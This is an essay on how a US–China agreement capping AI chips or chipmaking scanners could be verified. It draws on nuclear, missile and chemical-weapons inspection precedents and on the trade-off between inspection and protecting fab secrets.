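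In 1991 Argentina and Brazil promised not to make or test nuclear explosives, but they kept their enrichment plants and set no ceiling on reactor fuel. If Brazil doubled its fuel output and declared the increase, ABACC would have to weigh more cylinders, but Brazil would not have broken its promise. Verifying a promise to abstain still takes work, because inspectors have to account for the uranium, but it has the advantage that one confirmed bomb would prove a violation.

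There is no such proof for chips, because the United States and China would probably both want to keep making advanced ones, and the chip used to train a dangerous AI system may be the same product as the one used to answer customers' questions. So the two governments would have to limit how many chips they made, or what they used them for.

### Ten illegal scanners among 200

Suppose an agreement lets each side keep 200 DUV scanners but forbids a certain upgrade, and one side secretly upgrades ten of them. Inspectors pick 40 of the 200 at random. Each upgraded scanner has a 20 per cent chance of landing in the sample and an 80 per cent chance of escaping it. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

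1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent.

(The exact figure is 90 per cent, because inspectors never pick the same scanner twice.)

This assumes that the operator cannot predict the choice or undo an upgrade in time, and that inspectors always recognise the upgrade. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 65 per cent. If the operator has upgraded just one scanner, the chance is 20 per cent even with perfect inspectors. Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but will probably miss a single upgrade, which is tolerable if one extra machine makes little difference.

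*Verification Technologies* (1990), a study of missile treaties by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes this kind of sampling as one of the few cases in which it is possible to calculate the right number of inspections.

### Five per cent too many wafers

Now suppose the agreement caps each side at 100,000 wafers of AI chips a month. Inspectors estimate the true number with a standard error of 5,000, so about two-thirds of their estimates fall within 5,000 of the truth. Sealed counters would not remove this error, because they cannot show which passes went into AI chips. The inspectors raise the alarm only if their estimate exceeds 110,000, to avoid accusing a country that is obeying the rules.

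| True output (wafers a month) | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (exactly at the cap) | 2% |
| 105,000 | 16% |
| 110,000 | 50% |
| 115,000 | 84% |
| 120,000 | 98% |

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve. A country making 5 per cent too many wafers would escape notice in about five months out of six. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 105,000 and catch that country half the time, but they would then also accuse a country producing exactly 100,000 about twice a year.

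Inspectors would do better to add up a whole year's output. Over a year the excess is 60,000 wafers, while the standard error of the total grows only to about 17,300, because random errors partly cancel out. With the alarm again set two standard errors above the cap, the chance of catching the excess rises to 93 per cent. But errors cancel only if they differ from month to month. If the inspectors' method always came out 5 per cent low, they would miss the excess indefinitely. Waiting a year would also let the country make 1.8 million extra chips, at the 30 working chips per wafer assumed for the imaginary fab earlier.

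Both examples cover only declared scanners and fabs. A secret fab in another city would change neither the 89 per cent nor the 16.

Governments would also have to decide how large an excess matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States in the 1970s considered a treaty verifiable if militarily significant violations could be detected in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to detect smaller violations too, because a rival that broke treaties at will could do political damage even without gaining a military advantage. The stricter standard would require a far more accurate count of scanners.

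### A ban on missiles, then a ceiling

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a ban and then a cap within four years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

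The INF Treaty also nearly set a cap instead of a ban. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records that in October 1986 the two sides agreed on 100 warheads each. Nine months later Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accepted a complete ban. Inspectors confirmed each side's declared stock, watched the destruction of the missiles and checked that the old bases had closed. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in all. Short-notice inspections continued for another decade. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the yearly quota fell to 15 and then to ten, and the inspections ended in 2001.

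OTA explained that a missile ban is easier to monitor than a cap because it leaves no legal bases where illegal missiles can be hidden. If a limited number of missiles is allowed, illegal ones can use the same bases, crews and repair shops. A cheater might even rotate extra launchers through a permitted base so that inspectors always counted the right number, a trick known as "hot bunking".

Verifying START required much more information. Each side had to know how many missiles of each type the other had, where they were, and how many warheads each missile carried. The two sides exchanged databases, reported movements, shared data from test flights, and let inspectors check the warheads on missiles chosen at random.

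The negotiators agreed to count something simpler when the weapons themselves were too awkward to count. Under the rules in 1990, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even though it could carry several bombs. OTA noted that such rules would let each side legally deploy several thousand warheads above the nominal limit.

Verifying a cap did not necessarily take more inspections than verifying a ban. In the first 11 months of New START, which replaced START in 2011, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17, roughly as many as the INF Treaty's missile ban had allowed each year in the 1990s. The two countries also exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in that time. Most of the extra work in verifying a cap seems to be keeping the count up to date.

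A cap is nearly worthless unless both sides agree on what counts toward it. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as a deployed strategic warhead. Each side declared its own number, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that neither could confirm the other's. A cap on "advanced AI chips" would fail in the same way if the United States and China defined the term differently.

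Bans can lead to arguments about definitions too. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a missile called the 9M729, and Russia replied that its range was no more than 500 kilometres. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could look at features such as the size of its fuel tank. Checking a ban can therefore also require measurement. A ban on EUV scanners would have a clearer boundary, because EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light used in any DUV machine, but a ban on "advanced" DUV scanners would invite the same kind of dispute as the one over the 9M729.

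### Breakout

A party can comply fully with a cap until the day it withdraws, and breakout is easiest when the agreement has let it keep its factories and equipment.

START allowed this too. The Soviet Union had apparently tested one submarine missile with up to ten warheads, but was to deploy it with four. By refitting the missiles, it could have raised the load of a 16-missile submarine from 64 warheads to 160. OTA pointed out that the United States could respond by adding 96 warheads to each of its 24-missile submarines. Neither side would have had to hide anything beforehand.

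Capable countries keep this option mostly as insurance. OTA listed precautions that the United States could legally take in case the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty, including weapons research and factories able to build beyond the limits. Without such precautions, a country would rely entirely on its rival's good faith. But such a factory looks the same whether it is kept ready for a response or a breakout.

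With chips, the speed of a breakout would depend on what the agreement capped. Suppose a country's fabs could print 150,000 wafers a month and the cap was 100,000. The country could start 50% more wafers a month as soon as it switched on its idle scanners. If the agreement instead limited the number of scanners, so that together they could print only 100,000 wafers a month, the country would first have to obtain more machines. For EUV that would probably take years, and the rival would have a good chance of noticing.

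*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members of that draft treaty could normally sell each other AI chips, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The reason is that chips usually last only a few years, while the equipment goes on making new ones. According to the draft, dismantling existing chips and their supply chain would give much more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the treaty would keep both so that people can go on using today's AI.

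### Published limits on AI computing

Most proposals to limit AI set the limit on computing, not on chipmaking. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. The four are the draft treaty and three proposals from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. These proposals measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. The last column below converts their limits on computing speed into H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

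| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
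| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The strictest ban on training sets its computing threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. The draft treaty puts its limit slightly below the computing used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. The draft cites an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow much more capable AI every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. A cap on scanners or chips would likewise become less effective unless the two governments kept lowering it or, as the draft proposes, also restricted research into better methods.

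Inspectors would have to verify a ban on training runs above a certain size by accounting, even though it sounds like a promise to abstain. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre record what its chips do, let inspectors verify the records, and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. By the draft treaty's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. A centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to confirm that at least 61 per cent of them went to permitted work. A cheat could spread the run over many months, and over a year inspectors would have to confirm 97 per cent.

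This accounting works only for data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, mainly by their cooling equipment. An installation of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. They think outsiders cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is actively concealing it. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory, so inspectors need to know where the fabs are.

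The two proposals that cap chip production are the draft treaty and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The draft treaty gives no number for its yearly limit, but the limit should allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

Other proposals would limit what people do with the chips. IFP, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that governments identify the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks. If a company passed an agreed threshold, it would have incentives to move computing to safety research or to running existing models. To verify this, an inspector would have to know what the computing was for. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a narrower check, that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones. Amodo builds tools for such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

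Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler way to make the same distinction between running models and training them. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. An inspector could verify this by checking the cables, without having to judge the operator's intentions.

### Which limit suits scanners?

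The comparison below applies these lessons to scanners. It is inferred from the missile treaties and how fabs work, not from any published scanner proposal.

| Limit on | Could one finding prove a breach? | Would it limit AI chips? | Time needed for breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Yes, if every legal scanner has a tag | Roughly | Long, because new scanners take time to obtain |
| Location | Yes, if a scanner is outside its listed bay | No | Little change, but more warning |
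| Configuration | Yes for EUV, but often disputable for DUV upgrades | Partly | Depends on how fast staff can refit the machines |
| Output | Rarely | Most directly | Short, if scanners stand idle |

A cap on output comes closest to what the two governments care about, but it is the hardest to verify and the easiest to break out of. Limits on the number and location of machines are a better place to start.

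Tags can make a cap work much like a ban. OTA discussed attaching a hard-to-copy tag to each missile's main parts as they left a declared factory. If every legal scanner had such a tag, an inspector who found one without it would have found a violation and would not need to count the rest. A rule on where scanners may be kept works in a similar way. Hot bunking would be much harder with a 180-tonne EUV scanner than with a missile on a truck.

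A freeze is the simplest cap of this type, because any scanner not on the first register is illegal unless it replaces one that inspectors have seen destroyed. But that register has to be accurate. Before START, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built, and worried that some would never be counted. China's DUV fleet raises the same worry, since outside estimates could be wrong by a hundred machines. ASML's delivery records would help count its own scanners but not Chinese-made ones.

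Configuration is a useful basis for a limit when allowed and banned machines are easy to tell apart. For example, both countries could promise not to install any generation of scanner that neither yet operates. They would then be abstaining from that generation entirely, and neither would have to give up a working machine.

The two sides could also limit output without measuring it, by borrowing START's approach to bombers. The agreement would assign each model of scanner a fixed monthly output, whether or not the machine ran, and cap the total. For an immersion scanner running nonstop, Fedasiuk and Torres's figures imply about 200,000 wafer passes a month. Inspectors would only have to count scanners, and any that a country kept idle in reserve would use up part of its allowance.

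China would probably object, because many of its scanners print memory or car chips and few run nonstop. The agreement could assign a lower output to scanners in fabs that let inspectors confirm what the scanners print. A chipmaker could then choose to give up part of its country's allowance or show inspectors more of its work.

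## What could rival inspectors learn inside a chip factory, and can secrets be protected?

A rival's inspector could count a fab's scanners without learning much about how the fab makes chips. Checking what the scanners print is riskier for the owner, because the evidence is in the masks, wafers and production records.

### What a visitor could see

The table below is inferred from how fabs work. It separates what an engineer could notice on a walk-through from what she could learn only with data or long access.

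| Secret | Visible in passing | Needs data or long access |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | Makes of machine, labels on chemicals | Settings, timings and the order of the steps |
| Yield (the share of chips that work) | Very little | Test results, or output compared with sales |
| Layout | Number and spacing of machines, empty bays | How the fab schedules work between them |
| Customers' designs | Names on boxes and screens | Mask files, or a chip to take apart |
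| Suppliers' technology | The outside of a machine, stocks of spare parts | Manuals, software, a machine open for repair |
| Military production | Guarded areas, unusual labels | Order books and delivery addresses |
| Staff worth recruiting | Names, faces and job titles | Interviews and repeated contact |

The most valuable secrets in a chip factory are mostly hard to see. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and nobody could memorise the settings for them on a tour, but a label is easier to remember. Chinese chipmakers lack good light-sensitive chemicals, so seeing the product number on a bottle in a Taiwanese fab might save them months of trials.

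Inspectors could also work out some secrets from figures that look harmless. Suppose a fab reports 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and its only customer sells 120,000 of those chips a month. The wafers have room for 600,000 chips, so only about one in five works. An agreement that capped wafer production would therefore tend to reveal yields, even if inspectors saw no test results.

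The identities of key staff may be the hardest secret to protect. After five visits, an inspector would know which engineers solve the difficult problems and perhaps which of them are unhappy. Former ASML staff have already contributed a good deal to China's EUV prototype, so fab owners would take the risk of poaching seriously.

### Who would learn more?

Chinese inspectors would probably learn more about engineering. Even without interviewing anyone, they could see how a fab cleans its masks, stocks spare parts and staffs its repair teams.

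American inspectors would learn more about China's weaknesses. A Chinese ministry might object to inspections of a fab with poor yields, since inspectors could show Washington which shortages hurt most. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar fear in Britain in 1932, when the Admiralty argued against arms inspections because some British stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level" and other countries did not know it.

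Visitors can also learn things their hosts didn't realise they were revealing. In a history for *The Foreign Service Journal*, Pan recounts how a Chinese physicist arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), a more cautious Chinese testing institute declined in the 1990s to study seismic signals from mines with American scientists, because the work might have revealed the size of past tests.

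Inspectors who know less about chipmaking would learn fewer secrets, but they would also be easier to deceive. Someone who had never worked in a fab might believe a manager who called a new scanner part a routine replacement. An engineer who had run the same model could recognise an upgrade, but she would also understand the settings on any screen the staff forgot to switch off. ABACC accepts this risk when it borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries. In a scanner agreement, the engineer might return to a competing chipmaker the following week.

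### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can reward it for not arming. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they also reveal information that would help the other side in a war or an arms race. Inspectors therefore have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would gain more by exploiting what they saw than by keeping the agreement.

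The first of these conditions can be written as a sum. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *C*

where *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *R* is the reward the state would lose. *G* is what it would gain from success, compared with being caught, and *C* is the cost of trying.

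Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *R* is 10 and *C* is 1 (all invented numbers). Inspectors then need at least a 22 per cent chance of detection in each period if success is worth 40, and at least 67 per cent if it is worth 80. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose too many secrets. The two states could reach an agreement in the first case, with a chance of detection between 22 and 50 per cent, but not in the second. If openness carried no danger, they could always reach an agreement by adding inspections, however tempting it was to cheat.

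Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but by then he had none.

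The talks that led to the INF missile treaty show how negotiators can reduce the risk of exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed continuous inspection at a single factory, using a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

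The Soviet side changed its mind for a different reason. Its political leaders concluded that the armed forces were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders now thought the secrets mattered less, though the secrets themselves were the same. That makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders can't measure the danger separately from what governments believe about it. It also means politics can make an agreement possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or during social unrest can lead rivals to accept arms control, sometimes with intensive inspection.

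### Do fabs and ABACC fit the theory?

By this theory, what else is in the building matters a great deal. A fab that makes AI chips may also hold designs from dozens of customers, some of them military. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and found that agreements were least likely when civilian and military versions looked alike and the technology was used throughout the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone", which includes drones and cyber weapons. Civilian and military nuclear work can also look alike, but few industries use nuclear technology, so inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

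AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone. Scanners are a better case because they do only one job and are kept in a limited number of buildings, and inspectors can count them without knowing who will use the chips. The theory therefore suggests that a register of machines is achievable, but that a cap on output would meet much more resistance.

ABACC fits Coe and Vaynman's theory only because the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina was fairly mild. They expect inspections to be most dangerous at military sites, yet Brazil's navy let Argentines into Aramar, probably because it had little to lose. Brazil later kept its centrifuges at Resende covered when IAEA inspectors came. If commercial secrecy could cause a dispute with a neutral agency, it would cause more trouble between the United States and China, which are military rivals as well as competitors in chips.

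### Managed access in chemical inspections

The most detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can ask the treaty's inspectorate to visit any site in another member country. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how such a "challenge inspection" proceeds:

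1. The accusing country names the site and explains its suspicion. The inspectorate tells the host where the inspectors are going at least 12 hours before they land. None of them may come from either country, though the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.
2. The host can accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one. If the two sides are still arguing 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary applies.
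3. The host starts recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the landing, and the inspectors take over when they arrive. They may check lorries, but not people or private cars.
4. The host briefs the inspectors and points out anything sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their landing.
5. The two sides negotiate access to each area. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector.
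6. If the host withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.
7. The inspectors have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. Their report must say how much access they received.

Because of step 6, the list does more than give hosts excuses. A host may keep a secret, but it must still address the suspicion, and the treaty forbids using national security to conceal a violation.

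*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary challenge inspection. They had only trial runs to go on, because no country had requested a real one in the treaty's first five years. British trials had found that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. But the experts thought managed access mainly helped the host and gave inspectors few benefits, if any.

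The inspectors' chemical analyser, for example, had five settings that hid increasing amounts of data. The strictest showed only whether a listed chemical was present. With that setting, an analyst could not tell how well the sample matched, or even whether the machine was working. In the imaginary case, the host also let inspectors choose five of a laboratory's 15 rooms at random. If one room held the evidence, they had a one-in-three chance of picking it. Several experts wanted the inspectors to walk past all the open doors before choosing.

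A scanner agreement could borrow most of these steps, but the timetable would work better for machines than for chips. A fab would struggle to remove an EUV scanner in 108 hours but could easily remove wafers. They usually travel in boxes of 25, and a box would fit in a private car that inspectors had no right to search.

### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists have already tried to work together while protecting secrets. In July 1994 a State Department official asked for contacts between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle, who managed the China projects at one of the American laboratories, describes a small, unofficial programme under close government supervision. The scientists' main project was to prepare a demonstration near Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material. They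 also hoped to learn how each country could take part in inspections without revealing national security information.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox released a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. Members of both parties had approved it unanimously. *The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's charges that senior managers of China's weapons academy had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that meetings and conferences helped China to target American scientists. The exchange programme was cancelled in the aftermath, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

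Di Capua, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories involved, objected that everyone had recognised the risk from the start and that the Cox Report never mentioned the measures taken to manage it. The abstract of the laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) says that "elaborate controls" had been in place throughout. The physicist Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, complained that the Cox committee had listed losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation.

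Others doubted the wider charges. John Spratt, a member of the committee, called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had given China warhead designs on a par with America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The Cox Report tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability, according to an article published by the American Institute of Physics (1999). The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000.

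The critics do not show that the visits were harmless. Several of them had worked on the exchanges or supported them, and the Wisconsin Project (2017), which tracks weapons proliferation, cites US government auditors who found that China had obtained sensitive information during official visits to the weapons laboratories. But the passages Di Capua quotes describe China's opportunities and intentions, and do not identify a secret that leaked through the exchanges. A scanner agreement could face a similar charge, which is hard to disprove afterwards. Both governments could answer it better if they kept a sealed record of where each inspector went, what she saw and whom she met.

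### Laws an inspector would meet

Without new legislation, an inspector doing her job could break the law in either country. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Even a visual inspection counts if it reveals the technology, so a fab in Arizona might need a licence before a Chinese engineer could walk through. Since 2022 Americans have also needed permission to support the production of advanced chips in China. An American inspector who explained why a counter kept failing might come close to providing that support, although inspecting a fab is not the same as supporting it.

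Private owners also have rights. Tucker's experts noted that if an American company refuses a chemical inspection, the government must get a criminal warrant specifying where the inspectors want to go and why. A site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants.

China's laws are broader and harder to predict. Its state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence. Since 2023 its counter-espionage law has also covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase that could include a fab's production records. Other laws restrict exports of technology and require official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies. A Chinese manager who answered an inspector's question honestly might therefore be at greater risk than the inspector.

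Both legislatures would have to exempt inspections from these rules, and the agreement would have to list what inspectors may see, measure and take away. A general promise of cooperation would not protect an engineer if the police stopped them at the airport with a notebook of wafer counts. Taiwan has its own laws against passing chip secrets to China and would need similar exemptions.

### What each protection would cost

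The protections below come from nuclear, chemical and missile inspections. Their costs in a fab are estimates, since nobody seems to have tried them there.

| Protection | What it would hide | What inspectors might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed routes | Areas with no scanners | A scanner in a room off the route |
| Covers over equipment | Settings, chemicals, customers' names | An upgrade under the cover |
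| Yes-or-no measurements | Chip designs and exact output | Faults in the device, and cheating it was not built to detect |
| Vetted inspectors | Secrets from known intelligence officers | Clues that a rejected expert would have noticed |
| Escorts | Anything away from the inspection | Warnings from staff who are afraid to speak |
| Older plants first | The newest processes | Nearly all AI chip production |

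Limiting inspectors to set routes weakens detection only slightly if they can vary the routes. Suppose a fab offers several routes, each passing 60 per cent of the possible scanner bays, and inspectors choose one at random on arrival. They have a 60 per cent chance of passing an illegal scanner on one visit and a 94 per cent chance of passing it at least once in three visits. This works because a scanner is hard to move between visits. It would not work for a box of wafers, or for a room that no route passes.

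Covers also interfere little with counting scanners. Staff could hide the screens and chemical bottles but leave each machine's outline and serial number in view. Checking for an upgrade is harder because the sensitive part may be the one inspectors need to see. The fab could uncover that part on a few machines chosen by the inspectors, but this would reveal its design as surely as uncovering it on every machine.

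Yes-or-no measurements look most promising for checking output. A device might examine a wafer and report only whether its pattern was finer than an agreed limit. Inspectors would first test the device on one permitted and one forbidden sample, to avoid the chemists' problem of not knowing whether it works. The host would want to be sure the device recorded nothing else. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets a country inspect a foreign surveillance aircraft before takeoff to check that it carries only the agreed sensors.

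False alarms would still be a problem. If the device wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legal wafers and inspectors tested 200 a year, they would get about two false alarms a year. Because the device would show only a "yes", inspectors could not tell these from real violations, so the agreement would need a way to release more data after an alarm.

Vetting and escorts protect people as well as documents. Each government could reject a limited number of the other's candidates, and inspectors could promise not to work for a chipmaker for some years afterwards, though a long ban would deter the engineers with the most current knowledge. Escorts would stop inspectors from wandering off or recruiting staff, but they would also make private conversations almost impossible. Tucker's experts thought employees might say more in informal settings than in formal interviews. A confidential way for staff to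 contact the inspectorate would allow some private communication, though few Chinese engineers would be likely to trust it.

Starting with older plants carries the least risk but also has the least immediate value. An old fab making chips for washing machines has few secrets that a rival would want, and probably no scanner that could print an AI chip. Inspectors could still use it to find out whether their counters work, how long a visit takes and which covers get in the way. If a device revealed more information than its designers expected, both countries would discover the problem at a plant where the leak did little harm. According to Nextgov, the physicist Hui Zhang proposed a similar approach in 2014 for restarting the nuclear laboratory exchanges, beginning with "less sensitive activities".

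## Should the two powers inspect each other or create a joint inspectorate?

The United States and China would probably have to start by sending their own inspectors to each other's fabs, because neither is likely to let a shared agency decide whether its rival is cheating. They could still set up a small joint office to keep the register of scanners, run the sensors and arrange visits. Under any design, one government will eventually ask to see a building and the other will object, and the rule for handling such requests may matter more than who employs the inspectors.

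Argentina and Brazil almost didn't create a joint agency. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, the record of a 1996 workshop, ABACC's Marco Marzo recalls that in mid-1990 the experts expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. The two countries exchanged lists of plants and nuclear material in January 1991 and began inspections based on those lists before signing the treaty that created ABACC.

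### Three ways to employ inspectors

The table compares national teams, which the United States and the Soviet Union used under the INF missile treaty, with ABACC's borrowed inspectors and Euratom's permanent staff. Many of its judgements are inferences from how the three systems have worked.

| | National teams (INF) | Borrowed inspectors (ABACC) | Permanent staff (Euratom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Whatever each government can muster | Working engineers who know the plants | Career inspectors, who may fall behind the industry |
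| Independence | None; each side judges for itself | Partial; governments nominate the inspectors | Strongest; the agency hires them |
| Speed | Weeks to start | A few years to reach full strength | Probably slowest to set up |
| Cost | High for permanent posts | Low | High |
| Deadlock | A refusal becomes a quarrel between governments | Equal votes can end in a tie | A court can order access |
| Secrets | Findings go straight to the rival | Engineers go home to their own industry | Staff answer to the agency, though a rival may recruit them |
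| Political crisis | Lasts while both governments want it | Much the same | Harder to leave, but Britain did |

Euratom's design looks best for independence and for avoiding deadlock, but it relies on a court that the United States and China do not share. Staffing would also be difficult, because many of the people who know advanced scanners best work for ASML, and China would hardly regard engineers from an American ally as neutral.

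ABACC has a good way to give inspection teams the expertise they need. Marzo said it tried to send inspectors in pairs, one an expert in safeguards and the other in running or designing that type of plant. The safeguards expert would concentrate on the books and measurements, while the plant expert was more likely to notice an undeclared change to the equipment. A team inspecting lithography scanners could pair an auditor with an engineer who had run the same model. Borrowing the engineer from a chipmaker for a few days would also be easier than hiring her away.

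During a mission, inspectors count as officers of ABACC, not of their own governments. That distinction matters between Argentina and Brazil, but staff at an American fab would probably still see a visiting Chinese engineer as China's representative. The two countries would then bear the expense of a neutral agency without its main benefit, which is having inspectors whom both sides see as neutral.

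National teams are also quicker to set up. INF inspectors reached the factory gates a month after the treaty took effect. ABACC's inspectors spent a combined total of only 28 days at plants in 1992, its first year of inspections, compared with 562 in 1994.

ABACC is cheap, however. By an early count from NTI, it had made about 1,200 inspections for some $20 million, or roughly $17,000 each. The INF posts needed far more labour, with thirty people living beside one factory. That is almost 11,000 person-days a year, about 20 times what ABACC needed to inspect two countries in 1994.

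### What earlier treaties chose

Most pairs of countries have used their own inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties supplied the inspectors 95 per cent of the time in treaties between two countries, while an international institution supplied them 47 per cent of the time in treaties with more members. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

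These figures, from a two-day research event in April 2026, cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how many violations inspectors caught, and nobody has a list of the violations they missed. Many of the best-known two-country treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect the habits of one relationship.

The gap in remote monitoring has a similar weakness as evidence. The IAEA watches declared nuclear plants in many countries, and the nuclear test ban has a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. Both jobs suit permanent sensors, whoever employs the staff. The figures don't show that a US–China agency would use cameras better than two national teams. National teams have used such equipment too, operating cameras, sensors and an X-ray machine at the INF factory posts.

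### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, explains why the Americans chose to watch the missile plant at Votkinsk. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars.

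The United States had no factory with the same problem, so for reciprocity it offered a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missile. Each side therefore had one post, although the Soviet inspectors probably had less to find. After the treaty's first two years, both posts would close if the Soviet Union went a year without assembling look-alike missiles, and would reopen if it started again.

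By September 1988 most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and cooks, and a few military officers led them and dealt with the Soviet side. They lived on an approximately 2.5-acre plot beside the plant. A nurse who joined them in 1991 wrote that they had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, were often refused, and always had escorts when they went out. The Soviet team in Utah had more freedom and spoke to local clubs, but could not visit private homes.

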